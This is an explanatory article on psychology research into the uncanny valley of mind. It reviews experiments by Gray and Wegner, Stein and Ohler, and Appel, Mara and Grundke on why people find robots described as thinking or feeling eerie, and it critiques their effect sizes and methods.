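# Martina Mara's research on the uncanny valley of mind in humanlike machines

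## What is the uncanny valley of mind, and where did the idea come from?

The uncanny valley of mind is the hypothesis that machines become unsettling when their mental abilities seem too human, whatever the machines look like. It grew out of the uncanny valley, an idea about appearance that the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970. Psychologists have tested the newer hypothesis mostly by telling people that a robot, computer or virtual character can think or feel, and then asking how uneasy it makes them.

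Martina Mara, a professor at Johannes Kepler University Linz in Austria, is one of these psychologists. She studies how people experience robots and artificial intelligence. Robots themselves have "no consciousness and no psyche", she says in VolkswagenStiftung's interview *We Need Human-centered Robotics*. She has worked for years with the psychologist Markus Appel. In *The Uncanny of Mind in a Machine*, Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020), with Mara as fourth author, tested how eerie people find robots that can plan or feel. TU Chemnitz's *Medienpsychologie* page lists another joint paper, from 2021, on responses to a humanoid robot seen in real life, in virtual reality and on screens. Mara and Appel also wrote a meta-analysis of the uncanny valley with Timo Gnambs. The hypothesis came from other researchers. Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner ran the experiments on which it mainly rests,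 and Jan-Philipp Stein and Peter Ohler named it.

### Mori's curve

Mori's uncanny valley is a dip in a graph of how much people like a figure against how human it looks. Mori proposed that people like robots, dolls and puppets more as they look more human, but that liking drops sharply for figures that look almost human and recovers only for those that closely resemble real people. Ratajczyk (2025), in *Perceiving Artificial Agents*, recounts Mori's example of someone who shakes what seems to be a living hand, realises that it is prosthetic, and has an especially strong uncanny reaction. Mori also guessed that movement would deepen the valley, so that a moving figure would seem eerier than the same figure at rest.

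He ran no studies to back this. Stein and MacDorman (2024) point out in *After confronting one uncanny valley, another awaits* that he meant it as a guideline for designers and that academics later turned it into a research model. It has done well as a guideline, and many robot designers now settle for stylised or childlike faces instead of realistic skin and eyes. Mara similarly advises that a robot may have a head and eyes, but people must still be able to recognise it as a machine. While working at the Ars Electronica Futurelab in Linz, she had seen visitors recoil from the humanoid robots on show.

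Mori's curve concerns the body, and so did most early attempts to explain it. Some researchers blamed abnormal facial features. Others thought that near-human robots remind people of death, or that people are unsettled when they can't tell whether to classify something as human or machine, a possibility Mara also mentions. Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, suggested instead that a humanlike face might unsettle people because it leads them to see a mind behind it.

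### Two kinds of mind

The next question is what sort of mind, and Gray and Wegner could draw on a survey they had published with Heather Gray in 2007. According to Grundke's *Head and Heart* (2023), participants judged how far various people, animals, God and a robot had a range of mental capacities. A factor analysis, which looks for capacities that rise and fall together across the judgements, reduced these to two dimensions. Agency covered self-control, planning, memory, thought, communication and morality. Experience was the capacity to feel things such as pain, fear, hunger and pleasure.

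Agency and experience don't always go together. Participants in the 2007 survey saw adult humans as high in both, God as high in agency and low in experience, and a baby as the reverse. They saw robots as having moderate agency and no experience, according to the summary in *I, Robot*, a later set of studies on why robots seem threatening.

Gray and Wegner based their prediction on that last result. If people assume that machines cannot feel, a machine that seems to feel violates a deep expectation, which tends to make people uneasy. A machine that plans should not have this effect, since many machines already do something like planning. By the same reasoning, a person who cannot feel should also be unsettling.

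### A robot's face, a computer's feelings and a man without any

For the first of three experiments, Gray and Wegner recruited 120 people in subway stations and campus dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Each watched a twelve-second video of Kaspar, a lifelike robot from the University of Hertfordshire. One group saw its humanlike face, and the other saw it from behind, where only wiring and electrical parts were visible.

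Participants then rated how "uneasy", "unnerved" and "creeped out" they felt, each from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). Their eeriness score was the average of the three ratings. Gray and Wegner avoided the word "uncanny" because it is less common and people understand it less uniformly. Participants also rated whether the robot could feel pain and fear (experience) and whether it could plan actions and exercise self-control (agency).

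The face scored 1.77 on eeriness and the wiring 1.32. To judge whether a gap of 0.45 points is a lot, one needs to know how much people within each group differ from one another, and Cohen's d puts the two together:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) ÷ pooled standard deviation

The standard deviation measures the spread of the ratings, and pooling combines the two groups' spreads into one figure. Here the standard deviations were 0.80 and 0.57, which pool to about 0.69 for groups of equal size, so d is 0.45 ÷ 0.69, or roughly 0.65. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a d of 0.65 would mean that the average viewer of the face gave a higher rating than about three quarters of those who saw the wiring. Even so, the face did not frighten viewers much on average, since their mean rating of 1.77 is nearer to "not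 at all" than to the middle of the scale.

Viewers rated the two versions of Kaspar similarly on agency, but they rated the one that had a face higher on capacity to feel (1.71 against 1.30). Ratings of capacity to feel predicted eeriness, while ratings of agency did not. This fits the hypothesis, but it is only a correlation, and being unsettled by the robot might have made viewers readier to see feelings in it. The experimenters also knew which video each person was getting.

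The second experiment dealt with both problems by removing the face and keeping the experimenters blind to who got which version. Forty-five people read about a "Delta-Cray supercomputer". In one version it was like a normal computer but much more powerful. In another it could plan ahead, control itself and act independently. In the third it could feel "hunger, fear and other emotions". Such texts are called vignettes, short descriptions that researchers write so that only the feature of interest changes between versions. Grundke notes that the field relies on vignettes because they are cheap and give tight control, but that reading about a machine is very different from dealing with one.

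The third experiment used a man instead of a machine. Forty-four people saw a picture of him, described as either quite normal, unable to plan or make goals, or unable to feel pain, pleasure or fear. The table gives average eeriness in both experiments, with standard deviations in brackets.

| What participants read about | Ordinary version | Agency changed | Experience changed |
|---|---|---|---|
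| A computer that gains the capacity | 1.22 (0.24) | 1.36 (0.39) | 3.27 (0.61) |
| A man who lacks the capacity | 1.88 (0.67) | 1.98 (0.74) | 2.88 (1.04) |

In both rows, changing experience made a large difference, but changing agency made no detectable difference. The effect size d is about 1.1 for the man who cannot feel compared with the normal man, and about 4.4 for the computer that can feel compared with the ordinary one.

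A d of 4.4 is enormous by the standards of psychology, and a similar effect is unlikely elsewhere. Each group had only about fifteen people. Almost everyone who read about the ordinary computer chose the bottom of the scale, which makes the spread tiny and inflates d. Readers also had nothing to go on except a flat statement that the computer felt hunger and fear. The direction of the result is convincing, but the set-up probably explains much of its size.

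The comparison between feeling and planning also has a problem, because the text about feelings had a stronger effect than the text about planning. When Gray and Wegner checked that readers had taken in the descriptions, the text about feelings had raised perceived experience by 3.5 points on the five-point scale, while the text about planning had raised perceived agency by only 2.1. This difference may explain some of the gap in eeriness. The experiment with the man is better balanced, since the two descriptions lowered the relevant capacity by nearly the same amount (1.8 points for agency, 2.0 for experience), and there too only the lack of feeling disturbed people. It is therefore better evidence that experience matters more than agency, although it concerns a human being and not a machine.

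In a small side study, Gray and Wegner asked 28 people online how well words for agency and words for experience describe typical humans and typical computers. Humans scored far higher on both, and the gap was about as wide for agency as for experience. This makes the main result more puzzling, because people who are asked outright do not single out feeling as the thing computers lack. Gray and Wegner concluded that the emotional reaction follows a deeper expectation than the one people state. They also thought that a planning computer left readers calm partly because it was familiar. If so, the finding about agency would depend on what machines people are used to. Appel and colleagues later found that robots with agency were eerier than robots without a mind.

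Gray and Wegner did not claim to explain all of Mori's valley. They had used very few stimuli, and they cited evidence that monkeys also show an uncanny valley, which is hard to attribute to ideas about which things can feel. But they expected the effect to extend beyond robots, for example to a sophisticated chatbot that conveys emotions.

### Two strangers in a virtual plaza

The name came five years later, from Stein and Ohler's *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind* (2017). They put 92 participants into a virtual reality scene in which two digital characters had an emotional conversation. According to ZME Science, the conversation was ordinary small talk. A man and a woman in a plaza complain about the heat. She is frustrated at having so little free time and annoyed with a friend who is late, and he sympathises.

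Everybody watched the same recording, and only the explanation changed. Stein and Ohler told half the participants that humans were controlling the characters and half that computers were. Within each half, some heard that the conversation followed a script and the rest that the characters were acting on their own. Crossing the two made four groups of about 23 people each:

- people speaking spontaneously through avatars
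- people following a script
- computers following a script
- computers producing the sympathy themselves

The last group found the scene eeriest. The groups did not differ significantly in how human or how attractive they rated the characters, so appearance could not explain the result. Jonathan Gratch, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California who was not involved in the study, made the same point in *Beware Emotional Robots* (USC Institute for Creative Technologies, 2017). He said that what people think a thing represents matters, as well as how it looks and moves.

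Crossing the conditions was useful because if Stein and Ohler had compared only humans with computers, the result might have reflected a general dislike of computers that talk about feelings. But the scripted computers spoke exactly the same lines as the autonomous ones and bothered people less, presumably because the sympathy in a script still comes from its human author. The design cannot separate agency from experience, however. An autonomous program that consoles someone seems both to act for itself and to feel something, and either could cause the unease.

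The experiment also did not trace a valley. In Grundke's statement of the full hypothesis, people warm to machines as the machines' minds become more humanlike, up to a point where the response turns negative. Showing this would require a series of machines with gradually richer minds. Stein and Ohler compared four explanations of one scene. Gray and Wegner compared three computers and found no sign that people preferred a computer with a little mind to one with none. Researchers have mostly not explored whether a machine stops being eerie once its mind is fully human. The evidence supports only the drop in people's response, and the term "valley" is borrowed from Mori.

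### Why would a machine's mind be disturbing?

Stein and Ohler explained the reaction differently from Gray and Wegner. They suggested that people regard empathy and social understanding as uniquely human, and that a machine with these abilities threatens that special position. Stein and MacDorman later developed this idea, arguing that many people, especially in Western societies, believe emotion, empathy, creativity and higher thought set humans above everything else. This belief has a long history in the Abrahamic religions. A machine with the same abilities threatens people's identity and may also threaten their jobs. If this explanation is right, the reaction should vary with how much a person or culture cares about human uniqueness.

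Both explanations fit the autonomous computers in the plaza, but they make different predictions about humans. Gray and Wegner's participants were uneasy about a man who cannot feel pain. The violated-expectation account predicts this unease, even though such a man does not threaten humanity's place in the world. Stein and Ohler similarly found that human-controlled characters seemed eerier when their empathy was scripted than when it was spontaneous, which is also hard to explain by threatened uniqueness. Threatened uniqueness may still contribute to unease about machines, but it cannot be the full explanation.

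Direct tests of the uniqueness explanation have had mixed results. In the studies reported in *I, Robot*, students rated photographs of mechanical, humanoid and android robots. The more human a robot looked, the more students thought it blurred the line between humans and machines, and the more harm they thought it could do to people and their identity. How much experience they saw in the robot did not explain the blurring, and agency explained it only in the comparison between humanoids and androids. In a virtual café, however, Ratajczyk found that people with stronger beliefs in human uniqueness gave higher eeriness ratings to the most uncanny of four characters. Both tests varied how the robots or characters looked. The photographs are a weak test of an explanation about minds because students were not told that some androids could feel and others could not.

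## What happened when robots were described as tools, agents or experiencers?

Gray and Wegner's thinking and feeling machine was a supercomputer. Appel, Weber and colleagues (2016) extended the comparison to robots, which have bodies and some of which may come to work beside people who find them eerie. Their two-page conference paper, *On the eeriness of service robots with emotional capabilities*, with Mara as the last of four authors, compared a robot that can feel, one that can plan ahead and exert self-control, and one that serves only as a tool. People found the feeling robot eeriest, followed by the planning robot and then the tool.

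### A mind or no mind

Four years later, Appel and colleagues repeated the comparison in a longer paper with four online experiments. The vignettes described a new generation of robots as mindless "tools", "agents" that plan or "experiencers" that feel.

Experiment 1A produced the same order as in 2016, with the experiencer eeriest, then the agent, then the tool. In Experiment 1B the agent was again eerier than the tool. Appel and colleagues report a difference between the experiencer and the agent only for Experiment 1A. The evidence is therefore stronger that a robot with a mind is eerier than a robot without one. The evidence that a robot's ability to feel unsettles people more than its ability to plan comes from Experiment 1A and the 2016 paper. These may share data, because researchers often reuse the data from a conference paper when they expand it into a journal article.

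Later publications from the same circle report this less carefully. Grundke presents the full ranking as the finding of the 2020 paper as a whole, and Grundke, Stein and Appel do the same in *Mind-Reading Machines*, a study of robots that detect people's thoughts or emotions. Both accounts make the result seem better established than Appel and colleagues' own wording allows.

It is also odd that planning had any effect, since it had made no detectable difference to Gray and Wegner's computer. Sample size probably explains part of the discrepancy. With groups as small as theirs, an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if d is around 1 or more. Their planning computer scored slightly higher on eeriness than the ordinary one, with a d of about 0.4, but they would usually have missed a real difference of that size. Their result is compatible with a modest effect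 of agency, which Appel and colleagues may have been better able to detect.

The kind of machine could matter too. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation*, a 2026 paper, takes up Gray and Wegner's point that people already expect machines to plan. The point is convincing for a computer but less so for a humanoid robot, which could act on its plans in the same room as its owner. Grundke, Stein and Appel point to many studies in which people responded well to machines only when they felt in control. Unease about a self-directed robot might therefore be closer to ordinary worry about losing control than to the uncanny, and the usual eeriness ratings would pick up both.

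### The robot in nursing

In Experiment 2, Appel and colleagues specified where the robot worked. When the vignette placed the robot in a nursing environment, its mind had less effect on how eerie people found it.

Grundke, Appel and Stein (2024), in *Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities*, used the data from Experiment 2 to plan a later study. For the robot without a specified setting, they calculated that the experiencer caused more unease than the tool, with a d of 1.08. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the experiencer text would be more uneasy than a randomly chosen reader of the tool text about 78 per cent of the time.

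This is a large effect by the usual rule of thumb, though only a quarter of the 4.4 found for Gray and Wegner's feeling computer. It is a more believable estimate of how such a description affects readers. But it leaves out the agent description, so it can't show whether describing a robot as feeling is worse than describing it as planning.

The gap in eeriness between the feeling robot and the tool was smaller in nursing, either because people found the feeling robot less eerie there or because they found the tool more eerie. A designer might conclude that feelings suit a nursing robot, but only if the first explanation is right.

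Grundke's dissertation contains an argument for the first possibility. A concrete scenario may help people understand why somebody has given a machine a mind, which could change their opinion of it. Feelings have an obvious use in nursing, where patients expect someone to notice their pain and sympathise, so a nursing robot that feels would violate expectations less than a feeling robot with no particular purpose. Stein and Ohler's idea that such machines threaten human uniqueness fits this possibility less well. People regard caring for the sick as one of the most human activities, so a robot that did it with real sympathy ought to be more of a threat. If the experiencer did become less eerie, the result favours violated expectations as the explanation.

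Mara's remarks in the VolkswagenStiftung interview give the second possibility some support. She cites a European Commission survey of 27,000 people, who approved of robots in space research. "Robots are not really trusted any nearer than in space," she says, and acceptance is often very low in care for children and the elderly. If people dislike the idea of any robot in nursing, even one described as a tool would already make them more uneasy, and describing it as having a mind could add less to that unease. A machine that handles frail patients and feels nothing for them might also disturb people for a reason similar to why Gray and Wegner's man without feelings did.

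The nursing setting may have weakened the effect because the robot had a job at all, rather than because the job was care. Any job might make a robot less mysterious than one in an unspecified setting. An experiment could test this by placing a robot with feelings in a warehouse, where feelings have no obvious use. If the warehouse weakened the effect as much as nursing did, the usefulness of feelings would be a less plausible explanation.

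Experiment 2 is weak support for building emotional nursing robots, because the setting reduced the effect of the robot's mind but did not make people prefer a robot that feels. Mara herself hopes for nursing machines more like the robot described as a tool, such as exoskeletons that support carers' backs as they lift patients and transport robots that bring the laundry, but not "caressing and affectionate Androids". Staff would then have more time to talk to patients and show understanding, which she expects people will always do better than machines.

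### A story before the meeting

Mara and Appel had already tried to make a real robot less eerie by changing what people knew about it. For *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015), they had 75 people interact with Telenoid, a humanlike robot. OnFiction's *Research Bulletin* (2015), which puts the number at 72, describes Telenoid as the size of a puppet and able to transmit a human operator's voice, facial expressions and gestures. The participants met Telenoid at the Ars Electronica Center, an Austrian technology museum, and none had interacted with it before.

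Participants were first randomly assigned to read a short story with Telenoid as its main character, a factual leaflet about the robot, or nothing. The operator did not know what each person had read, and so could not treat the story's readers more warmly. The story's readers found Telenoid less eerie than either of the other groups did.

Mara and Appel had expected this from the meaning maintenance model, a psychological theory that people are disturbed by things that do not fit their understanding of the world and try to restore a sense of meaning. A story can supply that meaning by placing a strange object among familiar events and motives. If people only needed information about the robot, the leaflet should have helped as well, but its readers found Telenoid eerier than the story's readers did.

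This makes it harder to treat the nursing result as another example of the same effect. A sentence that places a robot in nursing is more like a leaflet than a story. Readers may have imagined a small story around the nursing robot, with a patient and a purpose, but this is a guess.

Mara and Appel also examined how the story had its effect. Its readers judged Telenoid more humanlike, which statistically accounted for the lower eeriness (researchers call this mediation). This fits Mori's curve if Telenoid sits at the bottom of the uncanny valley, where becoming more humanlike makes a robot less eerie, although the valley is usually taken as a warning that more human-likeness brings more unease. It is unclear, however, whether the change in human-likeness came before the change in eeriness. Participants were randomly assigned to read the story, but not to find the robot more or less human,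 so people who felt at ease with Telenoid may have been readier to call it humanlike.

The result also fits poorly with a simple version of the uncanny valley of mind. The main character of a story usually wants and feels things, so the story probably encouraged people to see a mind in the robot, yet they were less uneasy. One possible explanation is that a human was speaking through Telenoid. Stein and Ohler's participants were calmer about spontaneous sympathy when they thought it came from people behind the avatars, and the museum visitors may likewise have thought of Telenoid's words as a person's. Mara and Appel did not vary whether Telenoid could feel or plan, so it is unclear from their experiment whether a good story would make people more comfortable with a robot that has feelings of its own.

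### The robot's gender and the reader's age

In Experiment 3, Appel and colleagues varied the robot's gender in the vignette. Gender did not influence the differences in eeriness between experiencers, agents and tools, even though a common stereotype connects women with emotion and might have made a "female" robot that feels seem less odd than a "male" one.

This agrees with *Robot's Gendering Trouble*, a review of research on humanoid robots by Perugia and Lisy (2022). They concluded that a robot's gender most strongly affects how people stereotype it, and does not affect how likeable or acceptable they find it. Gender may thus change what people think a robot is suited for without changing how uneasy its mind makes them.

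A finding of no influence is better at ruling out a large role for gender than a small one, because it takes far more participants to show that something alters an effect than to show the effect itself. When planning their 2024 study, Grundke and colleagues needed only 48 participants for a 95 per cent chance of detecting the basic difference between two robots, based on an effect size of d = 1.08. They multiplied that number by eight, to 384, to test whether readers' personal characteristics changed the difference.

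Appel and colleagues also found some evidence that the effect of a robot's mind depends on the reader's age, and that the relation is curved. They fitted a quadratic relation, which in its general form is

effect of the robot's mind = a + b × age + c × age²

If c is zero, the effect changes by the same amount with every year of age. Otherwise, the relationship is curved, and the effect can be strongest or weakest at an age between the youngest and the oldest. The result comes from additional analyses, and a few people at the ends of the age range can easily change a curve of this kind, so it needs a study designed to test it.

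Other research offers little support so far. In a sample of 335 Americans aged 21 to 75, Grundke, Stein and Appel found no sign that age or gender changed people's responses to mind-reading robots. Those robots detected human thoughts and emotions but had none themselves, so the comparison is loose. A check for a steady trend with age could also miss a rise among younger people that is cancelled out by a fall among older ones. *Walking in the uncanny valley*, a study of how people accept a robot as a working partner, found that people's general attitude to robots predicted eeriness, but age mattered only in some combinations with other factors.

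### What a vignette can show

Grundke credits vignettes with low cost and tight control. Vignettes also let researchers study how people would respond to a robot with feelings. Mara says that no prototype suggests a conscious robot is possible in the foreseeable future, so researchers have to describe one or have an unfeeling machine act as if it had feelings. If participants are randomly assigned a description, researchers can also be fairly confident that the description caused any difference in the ratings.

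A text description leaves readers to picture the robot for themselves, and they may imagine a softer face or more lifelike skin on a robot that feels than on one that carries boxes. Some of the unease would then come from the imagined body. This is a problem for a hypothesis that is supposed to hold whatever the machine looks like. Showing everyone the same photograph would reduce the problem, but the result might then hold only for that robot.

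Readers also may not take in much of the text. In *Mind-Reading Machines*, participants read about a robot named Ellix, which could read thoughts in one version, detect emotions in another and do neither in a third. They spent an average of 43 seconds on the page with the description. Of the 374 people who had passed the earlier checks, 39 confused the thought-reading robot with the emotion-reading one. Grundke and colleagues sensibly excluded them, so the published effects describe people who read attentively. More casual readers may miss the distinction between the two kinds of mind.

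A vignette also states as fact that the robot has a mind. Someone who deals with an actual robot sees it hesitate or hears it say that it is sad, and has to decide whether it has a mind. Many people would decide that it doesn't. The experiments on tools, agents and experiencers leave out that decision and measure what people feel once they accept the premise, or at least play along with it. Their participants are more like people reading a company's announcement of a new robot than people living with one.

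The unease may not be about the robot itself. When readers learn of a new generation of machines with feelings, worries about lost jobs, the machines' possible suffering, or what engineers might build next could all contribute to a rating of "uneasy". To separate these worries from a reaction to the robot, researchers would have to ask people what they were uneasy about. They would also have to ask more than once, because a rating given a minute after first hearing of a robot with feelings may change after a week with one.

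## Does the effect hold in later studies and with real robots?

### Ellix in Germany and the United States

The effect holds with written descriptions. Grundke and colleagues tested it in 2024 in two preregistered experiments, one in Germany with 391 people and one in the United States with 617. Everyone read about a social robot, again called Ellix. One text described it as having a mind, and the other described it as a programmable helper. Readers rated their unease with Gray and Wegner's three words, this time on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives average eeriness, with standard deviations in brackets.

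| Sample | Ellix with a mind | Ellix without a mind | Published d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3.38 (1.66) | 1.91 (1.21) | 0.98 |
| United States | 3.78 (1.94) | 2.40 (1.76) | 0.74 |

The American figure is easy to check. The groups differed in size (290 people read about the robot with a mind and 327 about the one without), so each squared standard deviation counts in proportion to its group's size minus one:

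pooled standard deviation = √[(289 × 1.94² + 326 × 1.76²) ÷ 615] ≈ 1.85

d = (3.78 − 2.40) ÷ 1.85 ≈ 0.75

The 0.75 differs from the published 0.74 only because of rounding. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the text about a machine with a mind would be more uneasy than a randomly chosen reader of the other text about 70 per cent of the time. With this many people, the margin of error on d is roughly 0.16 either way, so even the low end of that range is a medium-sized effect.

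In scale points, the two gaps are nearly the same, 1.47 in Germany and 1.38 in the United States. The American ratings were more spread out, which lowers d, so the lower d doesn't show that Americans cared less about the robot's mind. Grundke and colleagues recruited the Germans, whose average age was 30, through chat groups and social media. The American sample mirrored the census in age, sex and ethnicity and averaged 47, and a more mixed group would probably disagree more.

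Both averages for the robot with a mind are also below 4, the midpoint of the scale. Given the spread of the scores, many readers must have scored well above 4, but the typical reader of a text about a robot that feels pain was only mildly uneasy.

It is less clear what made participants uneasy. The text describing Ellix with a mind gave it both agency and experience: self-control, memory and planning, but also hunger, fear and pain that were "truly sentient to it". The experiments can't separate the effects of the two. Ellix with a mind also acts on its own, while Ellix without one has "the ability to obey humans according to instructions", so some of the unease could be about a machine that nobody controls, whether or not it has an inner life.

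Two smaller differences also favour the tool. Only its text mentions sensors that keep it from bumping into people, and only its text gives it a useful job. An obedient robot with feelings and an independent robot without them would have made a better comparison.

### Who reacts more strongly

Before reading about Ellix, participants filled in questionnaires about themselves. Scores on two of these, negative attitudes to robots and technology affinity (how much a person likes to explore technical systems), predicted how much the robot's mind bothered them. The next table gives the extra eeriness of the robot with a mind, in scale points, for people one standard deviation below and above the average on each.

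| Readers | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Low in negative attitudes to robots | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| High in negative attitudes to robots | 1.96 | 1.63 |
| Low in technology affinity | 2.00 | 1.67 |
| High in technology affinity | 0.97 | 1.00 |

People who enjoy technology also found the robot with a mind eerier, by about a point, so the effect is not limited to people who dislike machines.

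Attitudes to robots mattered mostly because people who disliked robots found both versions of Ellix eerie. In the American sample, these attitudes accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in eeriness, and the choice of text for only 12 per cent. Allowing the effect of the robot's mind to differ with people's attitudes explained a further 0.4 per cent (1.9 per cent in Germany). The link between attitudes and eeriness is also partly circular, because the attitude scale includes items such as a feeling that robots will dominate society, and somebody who agrees with that has nearly said already that an independent robot will make them uneasy.

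If thinking machines threaten humanity's special position, as Stein and Ohler suggested, people with strong monotheistic beliefs should be especially disturbed by a robot with a mind. Germans who were more religious found both robots eerier, but more religious Americans did not, and religiosity did not widen the difference in eeriness between the robots in either country. This is only weak evidence against the idea because few participants were strong believers. Average religiosity was 2.03 out of 7 in Germany and 2.87 in the United States.

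Grundke and colleagues also measured the tendency to anthropomorphise, with questions such as how far a car has free will. They found no significant influence on the gap in either country, but both effects were in the same direction and narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.080 and p = 0.056). Pooling them gives a p of about 0.01, though this test was not planned in advance and is suggestive at best. If the effect is real, the robot's mind bothers people a little less when they are used to seeing minds in objects, as the violated-expectation account predicts.

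Personality seems to matter little. In their experiments on mind-reading robots, Grundke and colleagues tested six broad personality traits. Only conscientiousness affected how differently people responded to robots that detect thoughts and robots that detect emotions.

### Atlas and the hockey stick

The effect disappeared once people could see the robot. In *Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots by Depicting Them in Harmful Situations*, Grundke, Stein and Appel (2022) expected to find the usual aversion to a robot with a mind and then to reduce it by making people pity the robot.

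In their first experiment, 559 Americans read either that a robot could think and feel or that it was a simple tool. They then watched a 50-second video of Atlas, a faceless humanoid built by Boston Dynamics, which the experimenters presented as the robot in the text. Some saw Atlas put boxes on a shelf. Others saw a man with a hockey stick repeatedly push a box out of Atlas's reach and then knock the robot over. Everyone rated how likeable the robot was, from 1 to 5, on the Godspeed questionnaire, which is standard in robotics research.

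Presenting the robot as having a mind made no difference. Among people who saw Atlas shelve boxes, the robot scored 3.71 when presented as able to think and feel and 3.69 when presented as a tool. With this many participants, the experiment had about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a d of 0.24, so it would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the one for Ellix.

Perhaps the video had distracted viewers from the text. Grundke and colleagues ran a second experiment with 396 people, this time putting the description into the video with a narrator and subtitles. Viewers now preferred the robot with a mind (3.61 against 3.38, a d of about 0.27) and felt more empathy for it. They had probably absorbed the description, since a separate group of 423 viewers rated the robot's mind at 4.31 out of 7 in one version and 2.03 in the other.

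These experiments measured liking, not eeriness, so viewers could have liked Atlas and still been uneasy about it. In Ratajczyk's analysis of more than 220,000 YouTube comments about robots, eeriness was systematically related to how human a robot looked, but pleasantness and attractiveness were not. Atlas also never did anything on screen that looked like thinking or feeling. Grundke and colleagues suspect that its mechanical body made a rich mind hard to imagine, and they do not think the result refutes the uncanny valley of mind.

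That is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it makes the theory less useful for predicting how people will respond to real products. Much like the experimenters, a company that announced a robot with feelings would be making a bold claim about a machine that customers can watch carrying boxes.

The bullying was meant to create pity, and viewers did feel more empathy for the bullied robot. Those who felt more empathy also liked it better. But when Grundke and colleagues statistically controlled for empathy, the bullied robot was less likeable than the undisturbed one. They suggest that it looked incompetent, since one push toppled it, and a falling machine that weighs 89 kilograms could hurt somebody. They also propose that the uncanny valley of mind in their studies came from the robot's humanlike imperfection rather than from the mind they had described it as having.

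They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and neither measured competence nor varied it separately from the violence. Viewers may just as well have disliked the scene. The aversion also appears only after the ratings are adjusted for empathy. In the raw ratings, the bullied robot was slightly more likeable in the first experiment (3.84 against 3.70) and not detectably different in the second. The firmer result is that viewers showed no aversion to the robot's described mind.

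### When body and mind vary together

A mind may disturb people only in a humanlike body, which would reconcile Ellix with Atlas. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *More than appearance*, found this pattern in two experiments with 80 people each. The robots looked either mechanical or humanlike and had either low or high mental ability. People disliked the humanlike robots more, especially those with high mental ability, but mental ability made no difference for the mechanical-looking robots.

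Atlas looks mechanical, which may explain the lack of aversion to its mind. Readers of the Ellix texts saw no body, but they may have pictured a fairly human one when they learned that the robot could feel fear.

Mental ability also mattered only when the robot directed it at itself. When the robot used it to read other minds, the extra dislike disappeared, and Yin and colleagues recommend that designers give humanlike robots obvious social abilities. However, Grundke and colleagues found in both of their experiments that people find a robot that detects thoughts eerier than one that detects emotions, so the reaction may depend on what the robot reads. The pattern in *More than appearance* is also rather complicated to establish with 80 people per experiment. The Ellix researchers planned for at least 384 people to test whether an effect differs between people.

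*Matter Over Mind*, the virtual reality study in Ratajczyk's thesis, crossed the same two factors but had a different result. Participants interacted with a character that looked like either a robot or a human, and believed that either an AI or a human user controlled it. They found the robot-looking character eerier. The character's supposed type of mind did not reliably change eeriness on its own, but it combined with appearance to affect how likeable the character was, how realistic its behaviour seemed, and participants' heart rate and the electrical activity of their skin.

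The humanlike body was worse in one study and the robotic body in the other. This may be partly because humanlike figures are ordinary in virtual worlds but strange among robots. The studies also used different measures. Ratajczyk measured eeriness, while Yin and colleagues measured how likeable the robots were and treated this as the reverse of eeriness.

The two studies also tested different aspects of mind. Yin and colleagues varied how much mental ability a robot had, while Ratajczyk varied whether the mind was human or artificial. Telling people that an AI controls a character doesn't tell them that the AI feels anything. The virtual reality study is therefore closer to a repeat of Stein and Ohler's plaza experiment, in which computers that produced their own sympathy were the eeriest. It did not reproduce that finding for AI in general, but it is a poor test of whether a machine that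 feels is eerier than one that doesn't.

In both studies, appearance by itself changed people's reactions, but the effect of the mind depended on the body or was too small to detect.

### The robots people have actually seen

The largest body of evidence on real robots comes from Mara's own group. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* (Mara, Appel and Gnambs, 2022) is a meta-analysis that statistically combines the results of 49 studies in which people had met a robot or seen one in a photograph or video. The studies covered 3,556 participants and 131 evaluations of robots, all made with the Godspeed scales for human likeness and likeability.

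They then fitted a curve that could bend twice, as Mori's does. With h for a robot's average human-likeness rating from 1 to 5, and rounded coefficients, it is

liking = 8.94 − 6.19h + 2.28h² − 0.25h³

Predicted liking rises from about 3.7 at a rating of 2 to about 4.1 at a rating of 3. The curve flattens again near h = 4, three quarters of the way along the scale. Beyond that it turns downwards, as any cubic with a negative h³ term eventually does, but the downturn is not evidence about robots because the data included almost no human-likeness ratings above 3.5. The highest average rating was 4.14. A third of the evaluations were of one small humanoid robot, NAO, which is easy to tell apart from a person.

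The meta-analysis therefore supports the rise in Mori's curve but does not test the valley. Mara and colleagues state that this evidence can neither confirm nor reject the central claim about androids. Human likeness explained only about 5 per cent of the differences in liking between samples, so other factors account for most of what makes a real robot likeable.

They rejected Mori's guess that movement deepens the effect. Moving robots seemed more human than static ones, but people did not like them more or less. This deserves some caution, because only 19 results came from static robots and the coders often disagreed about whether a robot had moved at all. (Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect.)

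None of this tests the uncanny valley of mind directly. Mara and colleagues excluded robots that participants had only read about, which rules out the experiments on tools, agents and experiencers. They also did not compare robots by the minds people attributed to them. The closest evidence is that people liked robots that talked or made sounds better than mute ones. Communication is one of the capacities that make up agency, so a modest display of mind may make a real robot more likeable. But the talking and mute robots came largely from different studies and may have differed in many other ways.

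In a direct test, people would meet a physical robot, and the experimenters would vary what they say about its mind. Grundke and colleagues call for such experiments in laboratories and everyday settings. They also cite earlier work in which people reacted more emotionally to a robot in trouble when they were in the room with it than when they watched a video, so the calm response to Atlas may not carry over to meeting a robot in person.

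### MacDorman's objection

Karl MacDorman, who has written on the subject with Stein, also challenged the theory in *Does mind perception explain the uncanny valley?* (2024). He analysed ten experiments with a meta-regression, which looks for factors that predict how results vary across studies, and concluded that perceived experience is not the main cause of the uncanny valley.

According to Gray and Wegner's explanation of Mori's curve, a robot's human looks lead people to attribute feelings to it, and attributing feelings to it makes them uneasy. Even if the second step is right, the explanation can fail, because human looks may do little to make a robot seem to have feelings, or may unsettle people for some other reason.

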